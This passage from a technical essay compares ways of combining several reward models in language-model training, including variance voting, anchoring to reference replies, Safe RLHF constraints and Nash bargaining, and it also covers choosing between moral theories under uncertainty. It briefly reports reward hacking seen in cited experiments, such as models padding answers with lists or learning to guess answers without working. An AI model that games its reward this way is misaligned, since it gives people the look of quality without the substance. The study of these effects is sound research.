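This is a strong objection to resetting the scale in each situation, but it doesn't apply to a fixed exchange rate. For the uneven option to win after the first theory gains credence, a point on the first theory must be worth more than two points on the second. For it to win in the opposite case, a point on the second must be worth more than two on the first. No single rate can meet both conditions, so a broad variance rule with fixed weights on options avoids the bad plan. Gustafsson's case against that version depends on where the weights come from.

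### Agents that vote on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman turned these ideas into training methods for reinforcement learning. Philosophers usually discuss a choice between complete options, but a reinforcement learning agent takes many small steps, each of which affects its later choices. The agents moved around a small grid on which a runaway trolley was heading for X people, with X between 1 and 10. The table gives the scores for three versions of the task.

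| Action | Versions | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the trolley hit X people | All | −X | 0 |
| Divert it towards one person | Classic, doomsday | −1 | −1 |
| Divert it towards two people | Double | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man in front of it | Double | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger a disaster | Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

In variance voting, the agent learns the expected total score of each action on each theory, Qᵢ(s, a), given the situation s and how the agent will go on to behave. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

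credence₁ · (Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s)) / σ₁ + credence₂ · (Q₂(s, a) − μ₂(s)) / σ₂

Here μᵢ(s) is the mean over the available actions, and σᵢ² is the variance around that mean, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The rule is therefore broader than Lockhart's but covers only situations that arise in training.

Nash voting instead trains a separate learner for each theory. At every step, each learner spends part of a limited budget on votes for or against actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium and not to Nash bargaining, in which theories could seek a deal that multiplies their gains.)

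In the classic task, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track, because each learner spent its whole budget on its preferred action. With two trolley problems in a row, the number of people mattered somewhat, since a learner could benefit from saving votes for a more important choice. With variance voting, the number mattered even in a single decision. If we treat the task as a single choice, an agent following the variance voting formula diverts the trolley from two people only when credence in utilitarianism is above 84%, but from ten people when it is above 37%.

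The obvious compromise in the double task is to divert the trolley towards two people, which is almost as good as pushing the man under utilitarianism and far better under deontology. Variance voting chose this option when the credences in the two theories were similar. Nash voting almost never chose it, although it sometimes did if the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

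The doomsday task exposed the weakness of variance voting. Both theories give the disaster by far the lowest score, and the agent never chose it, but having it as an option made the agent divert the trolley less often under variance voting. Nash voting was unaffected. After normalisation, the disaster's score of −300 shrinks the gaps between utilitarianism's other scores, as the dangerous reply E shrank the gaps between harmlessness scores in the household chemicals example. By the same single-choice calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from ten people rises from 37% to 78%.

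A fourth task showed a problem that arises only in multi-step decisions. A guard protected the large man, so the agent had to lie before it could push him. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent often lied and then failed to push. That outcome is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. It happened because Q-learning scores the lie as if utilitarianism will also control the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by scoring each action by what the agent would actually do next.

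The experiments illustrate how the rules work, but they are weak evidence about how reliably agents would learn them. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, on tiny grids with scores they wrote by hand. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they chose the result that seemed closest to the equilibrium. They also constructed a case in which their variance-voting algorithm can never converge. The variances the agent encounters on either of two branches favour the other branch, so it keeps switching.

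### Later proposals

Later work has mostly looked for other ways to combine theories. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, formally define fanaticism and propose ranking options by their median score across theories, or by a mean that leaves out the most extreme scores. Both methods limit the influence of a theory with enormous stakes. But they also require a common zero, because finding a median means knowing whether one theory's score is higher than another's.

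*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends planning under moral uncertainty to actions with uncertain outcomes. Stakeholders rank the theories by priority, so they need no exchange rate between levels, and they can place several theories at the same level.

Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credences should depend on the situation and even on the action. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a hospital's insulin supply. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin will save, so they lower the weight of utilitarianism when scoring that action. They show that varying the weights by action can violate the Pareto principle, and they compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

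Another possible explanation is the arbitrary zero. Suppose action A scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, and action B scores 9 and 1, so A is better on both. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and deontology has the remaining weight, A gets 2.8 and B gets 5. Subtracting 10 from both utilitarian scores changes nothing about the theory, but A then wins by 1.8 to 0. If the weights were the same for every action, this shift would change both totals equally and leave the ranking intact. When the weights vary between actions, equalising the variance is not enough, and each theory also needs a meaningful zero.

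## Anchor rewards to reference answers and thresholds

Unlike standardising, a reference reply can give a reward a meaningful zero. A standardised harmlessness score of 1 means a reply is safer than most of its group, but the whole group may be dangerous. The alternative is to decide what counts as good enough on each quality before combining the scores.

### A score as the chance of being good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a reply good on a given quality if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. They want a policy whose replies are good on every quality, and they derive the reward that produces it:

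1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a reply is good on quality i is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref), where rᵢ,ref is the reference reply's score.
2. If judgements of different qualities are independent for a given prompt and reply, the chance of being good on all of them is the product of these chances.
3. By Bayes' rule, keeping only the good replies from the reference policy gives a policy proportional to the reference policy times that product.
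4. Training with a KL penalty gives the reference policy times exp(reward/β). With β = 1, the two policies match if the reward is the logarithm of the product:

reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

This is the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Any additive constant that the comparisons do not determine for a prompt cancels in each bracket. The slope of log σ is close to 1 far below the reference, 1/2 at the reference, and only 0.02 four points above it, so further gains there add almost nothing to the transformed reward.

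For the two replies that beat a reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, raw scores multiplied the odds of the better one by about 10. With β still at 1, the transformation reduces that factor to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

Wang and colleagues also compare a balanced reply, which beats each reference 90% of the time, with a lopsided one, which beats one reference 99% of the time and the other 45%. Their raw totals tie because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases. The transformation favours the balanced reply by 0.81 to 0.45, or 1.8 to 1.

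The independence assumption matters more as rewards are added, since separate reward models don't show how judgements of different qualities are correlated. If a reply has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, the chance that it is good on both is between 80% and 90%, and assuming independence gives 81%. With ten such qualities, assuming independence gives 35%, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 90%. Two copies of one helpfulness model violate the assumption completely, and the formula then counts helpfulness twice, as standardising does.

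### B ranks first

In the household chemicals example, the mediocre reference reply scores zero on both rewards. The chance of being good on both counts is then 72% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. The logarithms of these chances are −0.33, −0.22 and −0.36, so B ranks first, which is impossible with a positively weighted sum of the two rewards. B would still rank first if the two judgements weren't independent, because its chance is at least 79% however they are correlated, and the others' can't exceed 73%.

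The lead is small, so with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy gives B a probability of only 36%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that to 63%. Wang and colleagues likewise needed a weaker KL penalty to move the policy as far as raw rewards did.

Anchoring also avoids two weaknesses of standardising. Adding the dangerous reply E to the group no longer changes how A, B and C compare, because the references stay fixed. The transformation also can't magnify the 0.01 difference between the bread recipes' harmlessness scores, because its slope never exceeds 1.

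The unit still matters. B stays first if the harmlessness scores double, but if they quadruple, the totals become −0.04 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.31 for C. A, the least safe reply, wins because all three now beat the harmlessness reference at least 98% of the time, so helpfulness determines the ranking. This result follows from the definition of "good" if the larger scores came from more careful annotators, who would almost always prefer even A to the reference, but it is an accident if they came from an extra pass through the training data.

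The choice of reference matters at least as much. Suppose the developer uses a polished refusal scoring 3 as the harmlessness reference, or an expert answer scoring 3 as the helpfulness reference:

| Helpfulness reference | Harmlessness reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| 0 | 3 | −2.15 | −1.41 | −1.01 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.63 | −1.23 | −2.18 |

Each reply wins once. Raising a reference gives its reward more influence, so a reference does much of the work of a weight.

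Calibrating against the reference policy removes a reward model's arbitrary unit as well as its arbitrary zero. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with the reply's rank, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's replies to the same prompt. The reference policy's calibrated scores then have the same distribution for every reward model, and multiplying the raw scores by four doesn't change them. But equally safe bread recipes again get scores spread over the whole range.

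One baseline in *CSPF* (2026) is a hybrid that normalises each score, then centres it and applies log σ. Normalising also removes the unit, but a normalised score is no longer a log odds, so applying σ to it no longer gives the probability that a person would prefer the reply.

### Tests of the transformation

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's data, which has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters. In the combined experiment, they trained the policy only on prompts from the helpfulness dataset. To set the references, they sampled 64 replies per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the scores' mean and spread. The helpfulness reference was the 75th percentile.

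Wang and colleagues compared the transformed rewards with weighted sums, trying nine weights and keeping the best. A reply counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, according to a larger reward model that was not used in training. The transformed rewards did better at every distance from the starting model. They also did better without training, when used only to pick the best of up to 191 sampled replies. This second comparison separates the ranking rule from the effects of optimisation.

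The measure favours the transformation, which optimises almost exactly for winning on both counts. The judge also learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their mistakes. In tests with one reward, the transformation reduced some familiar reward hacks, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Applying log σ without a reference for each prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

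Later tests were less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a single reward. After one pass through the data, a judge correcting for length preferred the trained model to the starting model in these shares of cases:

| Reward used in training | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
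| Standardised score | 0.03% |
| log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid-centred transformation prevented the collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues attribute the plain sigmoid's advantage to its being bounded, since log σ can still fall without limit. They found a smaller effect with GRPO. Their experiment can't show which rule combines rewards better. Adding plain sigmoids would give the expected number of qualities on which a reply is good, so a perfectly helpful but certainly harmful reply would still score 1 out of 2.

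Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, identified a case in which the transformation has no effect. They trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens, each either 0 or 1. After their scaling and centring, each transformed reward is −0.13 or −2.13, so the total is −0.25, −2.25 or −4.25 for two, one or no successes. These totals are evenly spaced, so GRPO's standardising gives the same advantages as a plain sum. The transformation favours balanced replies because its curve bends between low and high scores, but a reward with only two values has no intermediate scores for the bend to affect.

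Under both rules, the model learned to guess without showing any work. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 12.5% of problems correctly with the transformation and 11.9% with the plain sum, compared with 31.0% when trained on correctness alone.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, set an explicit threshold τ in place of a reference reply. In their best version, the transformed harmlessness reward is

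2(r − τ) at or below the threshold, and log(1 + r − τ) above it

They added this to the raw helpfulness reward and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger Gemma model judged its replies more harmless than those of a model trained on the plain sum in 75% of the cases without a tie (55% were ties), and more helpful in 52%. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line made the model somewhat less harmless and more helpful, so doubling the penalty below the threshold produced much of the gain.

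They chose τ = 0 after searching over a few values. Since each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, that threshold may be strict for one question and lax for another. In the household chemicals example, A ranks first with a harmlessness threshold of 0, B with 2 and C with 3.

### Constraints and their multipliers

A threshold can also act as a constraint, so that the developer maximises one reward while keeping another above a minimum. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost, where cost is a learned score for harmfulness. The policy trains on

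helpfulness − λ · cost

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the cost is below the limit. Training therefore sets the weight of cost relative to reward, and the developer chooses only the limit.

Suppose a policy choosing among A, B and C must have an average harmlessness of at least 2, and the KL penalty is negligible. The multiplier settles at 1.5, where A and C tie, and the best policy writes each half the time. If the harmlessness scores and the threshold both double, the multiplier falls to 0.75 and the policy stays the same. But if the scores double and the threshold stays at 2, A meets the threshold on its own, so the policy always writes A. The multiplier can offset a change in the harmlessness scale only if the threshold is rescaled by the same factor or is zero.

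A threshold of zero is useful only if zero means something. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers label each reply safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, as well as compare pairs. The cost model's training objective gains a term

log σ(s · cost), with s = +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one

This is equivalent to comparing every reply with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a reply as safe if its cost is zero or less. Dai and colleagues add an adjustable margin d to the limit. Since d is in units of cost, any nonzero value makes the result depend on the unit again.

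In the example with A, B and C, the constraint allows a policy that writes the most dangerous reply half the time, because C's safety raises the average. Requiring every reply to score at least 2 would have selected B. Dai and colleagues first state the constraint for every reply, but replace it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each reply meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method doesn't formally guarantee even the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one later method adds a high-confidence guarantee and another constrains the distribution of costs.

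Human evaluators nonetheless found a 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and more harmless after three rounds of Safe RLHF.

Without safety labels, a limit can be hard to interpret. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety while requiring an average helpfulness of at least −0.6473. The starting policy averages −0.8867, so it must improve by about 0.24 points. If every helpfulness score were one point higher and the limit stayed the same, the starting policy would already pass. Stating the limit as an improvement over the starting policy would avoid this, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference between two averages.

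Ted Moskovitz and colleagues choose limits from evidence about over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method as finding the reward level beyond which more training stops improving a trusted measure of quality, then training only up to that level. This gives the limit a practical meaning, but finding it requires the trusted measure. They also keep each multiplier between −1 and 1, so it can't absorb every change of unit. In the example above, it would need to reach 1.5.

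Other variants leave part of the problem to the developer. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) learns multipliers for the constrained rewards but still needs weights for the other rewards. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive multiplier, so the penalty's strength again depends on the scale of the cost.

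An adaptive multiplier can also adjust too late. Li and colleagues required at least half the replies to be short. Once most replies were short, the multiplier dropped to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. By then the 1.7-billion-parameter model had learned to guess, and it finished with 12.7% of its answers correct. Two Llama models on an easier set of problems stayed above 60% correct, compared with 76.6% for training on correctness alone.

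### Llama 2's switch

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a rule that uses one reward at a time. The reward was the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe replies or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A question about dangerous chemicals would probably have the tag, in which case C would win however little it helped.

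On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, which gives the threshold an empirical meaning. But it caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would be rewarded for helpfulness alone.

The rule needs no exchange rate, but it does need level comparability, because replies to the same prompt can be scored by different models. On an untagged prompt, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 gets that score as its reward, so it beats a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The shared range of 0 to 1 doesn't make 0.14 for safety better than 0.05 for helpfulness.

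Meta then applied the inverse of σ to make the chosen score unbounded again, and whitened (standardised) the result. Because whitening came after the choice between the safety and helpfulness scores, it balanced the reward against the KL penalty without changing the relation between safety and helpfulness. In DeepSeek-R1's 2025 recipe, the prompt alone determines which of the two learned rewards applies, which avoids the mixed comparison.

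Li and colleagues propose a gate for rewards that are either 0 or 1. A wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short answer gets 1. Given four attempts at each problem, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58% of the problems after training with the gate, 22% with the plain sum and 63% with correctness alone. Its answers were 44% shorter with the gate than with correctness alone. The gate suits this case because brevity has no value in a wrong answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to order this way, because a harmless reply that doesn't help is also a failure.

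### Who chooses the anchor

In every method here, the developer chooses a reference, a threshold or an order of priority instead of a weight, but that choice can still depend on a weighting of the objectives. Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because they found that a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best in the ordinary sum. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their threshold and penalty to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness win rates, which values a percentage point of each equally.

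In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers decide which replies are unsafe, but the researchers wrote the 14 harm categories and set the margin. This approach has an advantage over choosing weights, because a doctor or lawyer can read a reference reply or a list of harms and say whether it sets the right standard. They can't judge whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.6 without seeing what the trained model does.

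A reference answer has to suit the prompt. For harmlessness only, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, which is sensible when the prompt asks for help building a weapon. But when the prompt asks for a bread recipe, a harmless answer and a refusal should be about equally safe, so even an ideal answer has only about a 50% chance of counting as good.

Li and colleagues try to automate the choice. They train briefly on each reward alone and give priority to the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, on the theory that a large movement means the policy has found a shortcut. This method selected correctness in all of their settings. They acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what people want. If the starting model readily answers dangerous questions, a safety reward may have to move the policy a long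 way, and the test would then give priority to another reward.

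## Multiply gains, as in Nash bargaining

A developer who has chosen a reference reply can also multiply gains instead of adding rewards. The gain on each reward is the reply's score minus the reference reply's score, and the reply with the largest product wins. In the household chemicals example, the products are 4 for A, 4.6 for B and 3 for C. Doubling the harmlessness scores doubles all three products, so B still wins.

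The same is true when any reward is multiplied by any positive factor, so nobody has to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. If the reward is the logarithm of the product, β = 1 and the starting probabilities are equal, the ideal policy writes B 40% of the time, A 34% and C 26%, whatever the units. Standardising also removes the units, but it lets replies D and E reverse the order of A and C in some cases. D and E can't change that order when gains are multiplied, because each product depends only on one reply and the reference.

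### Nash's axioms

The rule comes from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people should reach when they can cooperate in several ways. Each person's utility has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Nash removed the first by giving a utility of zero to the outcome in which the two do not cooperate, which economists now call the disagreement point. The unit stayed free. The solution then has to meet four conditions:

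- Changing either person's unit does not change the deal.
- No other available deal is better for both people.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Removing deals that the two would not have chosen does not change their choice.

The last condition is often called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, like Arrow's, but it concerns only the winning option. Maximising the product of gains is the only rule that meets all four, and the proof is short:

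1. Find the available outcome with the largest product, and choose units so that it gives each person a gain of 1.
2. No available outcome now has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
3. Imagine a larger, symmetric set of outcomes that contains all the real ones and in which gains still add up to at most 2. The second and third conditions select (1, 1) from it.
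4. Going back to the real set removes only outcomes that lost, so (1, 1) wins there too.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale. If all of Jack's numbers were multiplied by ten, this deal would still have the highest product, but a rule that maximised the sum of their gains would have Bill give up all five of his objects and get back at most the pen.

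Nash's solution picks one outcome, whereas reward training needs a score for every reply. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned the product into a full ranking of the possible states of a society. They measured each person's utility from an "origin", a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and derived the formula

welfare of x = log(u₁(x) − u₁(origin)) + … + log(uₙ(x) − uₙ(origin))

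from versions of the Pareto principle, independence, anonymity and continuity. Economists call the product, or its nth root, Nash welfare. It is the equal-weight case of the product of powers that Weymark and Tsui derived for positive scores on ratio scales.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the solution a second way, by modelling how people would negotiate. Rewards don't negotiate, so the case for multiplying their gains rests on the axioms.

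### A weighted sum with moving weights

Write g₁ and g₂ for the gains. A small change in them changes the logarithm of the product by

change in g₁ / g₁ + change in g₂ / g₂

This is a weighted sum with weights 1/g₁ and 1/g₂, so the reward that has gained less gets the larger weight. At reply A, where the gains are 4 and 1, a small improvement in harmlessness counts four times as much as an equal improvement in helpfulness. At reply C, where the gains are 1 and 3, the improvement in harmlessness counts a third as much. Doubling the harmlessness scores halves that reward's weight, so the doubling has no effect.

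Each weight grows without limit as its gain approaches zero, which amplifies errors in the reward model. An error of 0.1 in A's harmlessness score changes A's product by 10%. If A's true harmlessness gain were only 0.1, the same error could double the product or reduce it to zero.

### Where to put the zero

Adding 3 to every harmlessness score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. But if the developer keeps zero as the disagreement point, the products become 16, 11.5 and 6, and A wins instead of B. The winner therefore depends on where each scale's zero is set, although it doesn't depend on the scale's unit. Comparisons can determine the difference in score between a reply and any reference the developer chooses, but they can't determine which reference to choose.

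In Nash's setting, the disagreement point is the fallback two people actually get if they fail to agree. With reward models, the designer chooses it, and the choice affects which reward has more influence. As *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes, a better fallback strengthens a player's bargaining position. Adding 3 to the harmlessness scores has the same effect as lowering harmlessness's fallback by 3, and it makes the least safe reply win.

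The reference policy's average score on each reward is a natural baseline for measuring gains, because it is what the developer keeps if training achieves nothing. But training starts from the reference policy, so the average gains are exactly zero at first, and many early samples will score below the baseline on at least one reward.

A refusal seems to represent "no deal" more literally, but it is also very safe. If it scores 3 on harmlessness, the harmlessness gains are −2 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. No reply improves on the refusal on both rewards, so there is nothing to bargain over.

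The worst available reply on each reward, a practical version of Kaneko and Nakamura's origin, avoids negative gains. It brings back the dependence on irrelevant replies, as the safe but useless reply D and the dangerous reply E show:

| Zero for each reward | Helpfulness zero | Harmlessness zero | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reply | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Lowest score once D is available | −4 | 0 | 8 | 12.6 | 15 |
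| Lowest score once E is available | 0 | −4 | 20 | 13.8 | 7 |

One could also compute the disagreement point. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) describes a general optimiser for several objectives that first lets them compete until they reach an equilibrium, then bargains over improvements on that point. The optimiser uses the logarithm of the product of the gains only where every gain is positive.

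A language model's samples won't all meet that condition. The developer could replace every gain below some small positive number with that number, but this floor is in the reward's own units, so doubling the scores changes which replies it affects. The log-sigmoid transformation of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoids negative factors by multiplying probabilities, but it also depends on the reward's units.

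OpenAI avoided the difficulty by defining in words what a score of zero means. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training of GPT-5, in which the reward is helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A safety score of 1 means full compliance with a written policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and borderline cases fall in between. A reply that scores 0 for safety therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but useless reply also gets none, so the helpfulness score credits good refusals by counting clear explanations and safe alternatives as indirect help.

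Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. When a request could serve either good or bad ends, the model trained with the product was safer than the one trained to refuse, and it was about as safe on plainly malicious requests. This supports judging the reply instead of the request, but it provides little evidence about multiplication, because no model in the comparison learned from the sum of the same two scores.

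### Several groups of users

The rewards can also belong to different groups of people. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three replies. Half the users score them 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half score them 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons makes the three replies look equally good. Learning a reward for each group and multiplying the two gives 0, 1/4 and 0, which selects the second reply, the compromise.

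Their method learns a reward for each group from that group's comparisons, assuming all the rewards draw on a small set of shared features. To allow for error in the learned rewards, it scores each policy using the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data, then picks the policy with the highest product of the groups' average rewards. They prove that, if the data cover the relevant replies well enough, the loss from using learned rewards instead of the true ones shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per group.

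Zhong and colleagues prove the same rate for the product, the sum and the lowest reward, so their guarantee gives no reason to prefer the product. Their simulation, with 24 groups and nine replies to each of three prompts, doesn't give one either, because every method that kept the groups separate used the product. It does show the value of keeping the groups separate, since their method beat a pooled reward model at every sample size.

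To keep every reward positive, they add the same constant C₀ to all of them. They point out that changing C₀ can change which policy wins, so their guarantees hold only for a given C₀. A large constant also undoes the product's main advantage:

(C₀ + r₁)(C₀ + r₂) = C₀² + C₀(r₁ + r₂) + r₁r₂

When C₀ is large, the middle term, which is a plain sum, decides the ranking. With C₀ = 10, the products for A, B and C are 154, 147.6 and 143. Doubling the original harmlessness scores makes the products 168, 172.2 and 176, so the winner changes from A to C, as it does when the rewards are added.

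### One reply or an average of many

So far the products for A, B and C have used the scores of a single reply, while Zhong and colleagues multiply a policy's average rewards. The two rules can disagree. Suppose a policy writes A with probability p and C otherwise. Its average gains are 1 + 3p on helpfulness and 3 − 2p on harmlessness, and their product is

(1 + 3p)(3 − 2p) = 3 + 7p − 6p²

The product of average gains peaks at 5.04 when p = 7/12, where the average gains are 2.75 and 1.83. A policy that always writes B gets 4.6. If the KL penalty is negligible, maximising the product of averages therefore produces a policy that gives the most dangerous of the three replies 58% of the time.

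At that point, the moving weights make one point of harmlessness worth 2.75/1.83 = 1.5 points of helpfulness, the rate at which A and C tie. Multiplying averages therefore amounts to finding a weight automatically and then using a weighted sum, and no weighted sum selects B.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, reject the product of averages for a similar reason. They imagine a policy that gives two users rewards of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) otherwise. Each user averages 0.5, so the policy looks fair, but one user gets nothing each time. They maximise the average of the product instead, which favours giving both users slightly less than 0.5 every time over this policy.

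In tasks with many steps, that goal is much harder to compute. Fan and colleagues consider an agent that hands out objects one at a time, each to a single user. Finding the allocation with the highest product of total utilities is a known hard problem, and no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy unless P = NP. The best product of averages, however, can be computed efficiently. Their learning algorithm tracks what each user has already received, because a fair choice of dessert this week depends on who got their favourite last week. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum.

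This difficulty doesn't arise when a language model gets one set of scores for a complete reply. The logarithm of the product of the reply's gains is then an ordinary reward, so the usual training methods apply.

### Bargaining over each update

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, apply Nash's solution to the training steps themselves. Their algorithm, Nash-MTL, trains one model on several tasks. Each task has a gradient gᵢ, taken here as the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that task fastest. The benefit of an update Δ to task i is the inner product gᵢ · Δ, and the disagreement point is no update at all. Maximising the product of benefits over updates of limited size gives a weighted sum of the gradients:

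Δ = α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ, where αᵢ (gᵢ · Δ) = 1 for every task

A task that benefits little from the combined update gets a large weight, as in the log-product. With only two tasks, the solution scales both gradients to the same length and adds them, whatever the angle between them. This is much like standardising and adding. *OC-OPD* (2026) works out the two-signal case with unequal bargaining weights. If the weights are 3 to 1 and the gradients are at right angles, the first gradient counts √3 (about 1.7) times as much as the second.

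Nash-MTL doesn't need a common unit for the rewards, and it doesn't need a chosen zero either, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient. In effect, the current policy is the disagreement point at every step. But training no longer maximises any fixed combination of the rewards, so the final trade-off can depend on the starting point and path of training.

Navon and colleagues regard scale invariance as the only one of Nash's axioms that isn't obviously natural for this problem, but they defend it because it stops one large gradient from dominating. Their results on a benchmark for predicting several properties of molecules support this defense. Compared with training a separate model for each property, one shared model did 178% worse on average with a plain sum, 78% worse with a simpler scale-invariant method and 62% worse with Nash-MTL. The simpler method therefore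 achieved most of Nash-MTL's improvement over the sum without bargaining.

The method also needs a separate gradient for every reward, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Recomputing the weights only every few steps cut the running time by up to a factor of ten, but sometimes noticeably reduced performance. The evidence for language models is mixed. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) found that Nash-MTL improved accuracy, brevity and clarity together on one small Qwen model but sacrificed accuracy on another.

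### Bargaining between moral theories

Bargaining is also an alternative to giving rival moral theories equal variance. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled the theories a person finds plausible as parties bargaining over what the person should do. They used the form of Nash's solution that allows unequal bargaining power by giving each gain its own exponent. They tentatively concluded that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

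*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends a more specific proposal, the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory is allotted a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome in which each share is spent as its theory recommends, and bargaining changes that outcome only if both sides gain.

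One of their cases involves Jane, who has savings to give away and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If a share f of the money goes to fertility treatment, c to contraception and m to malaria nets, the two theories value the result at

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception is worth zero to both, because the effects cancel. Spending it all on nets is worth 3 to both, and this is the Nash solution. If the anti-natalist's values were ten times as large, the Nash solution would still be nets, but maximising expected choiceworthiness would put all the money into contraception.

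Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection is that the answer depends on how many choices the theories bargain over at once. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one and strongly favours the extinction cause. A common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Suppose each theory gains 10 points if its strong preference is followed and 1 point if its slight preference is. Bargaining over each choice separately leads to two coin tosses, which give each theory 5.5 points on average. Bargaining over both at once gives each theory its 10-point choice.

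Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both choices together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life.

The same question about scope arises in reward training. Multiplying the gains for each reply is like bargaining over each choice separately, while multiplying a policy's average gains over all prompts is like bargaining over everything at once. The second approach lets a policy favor helpfulness on bread recipes in exchange for favoring caution on chemicals. It also permits the lottery between A and C.

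### Split rewards and unequal stakes

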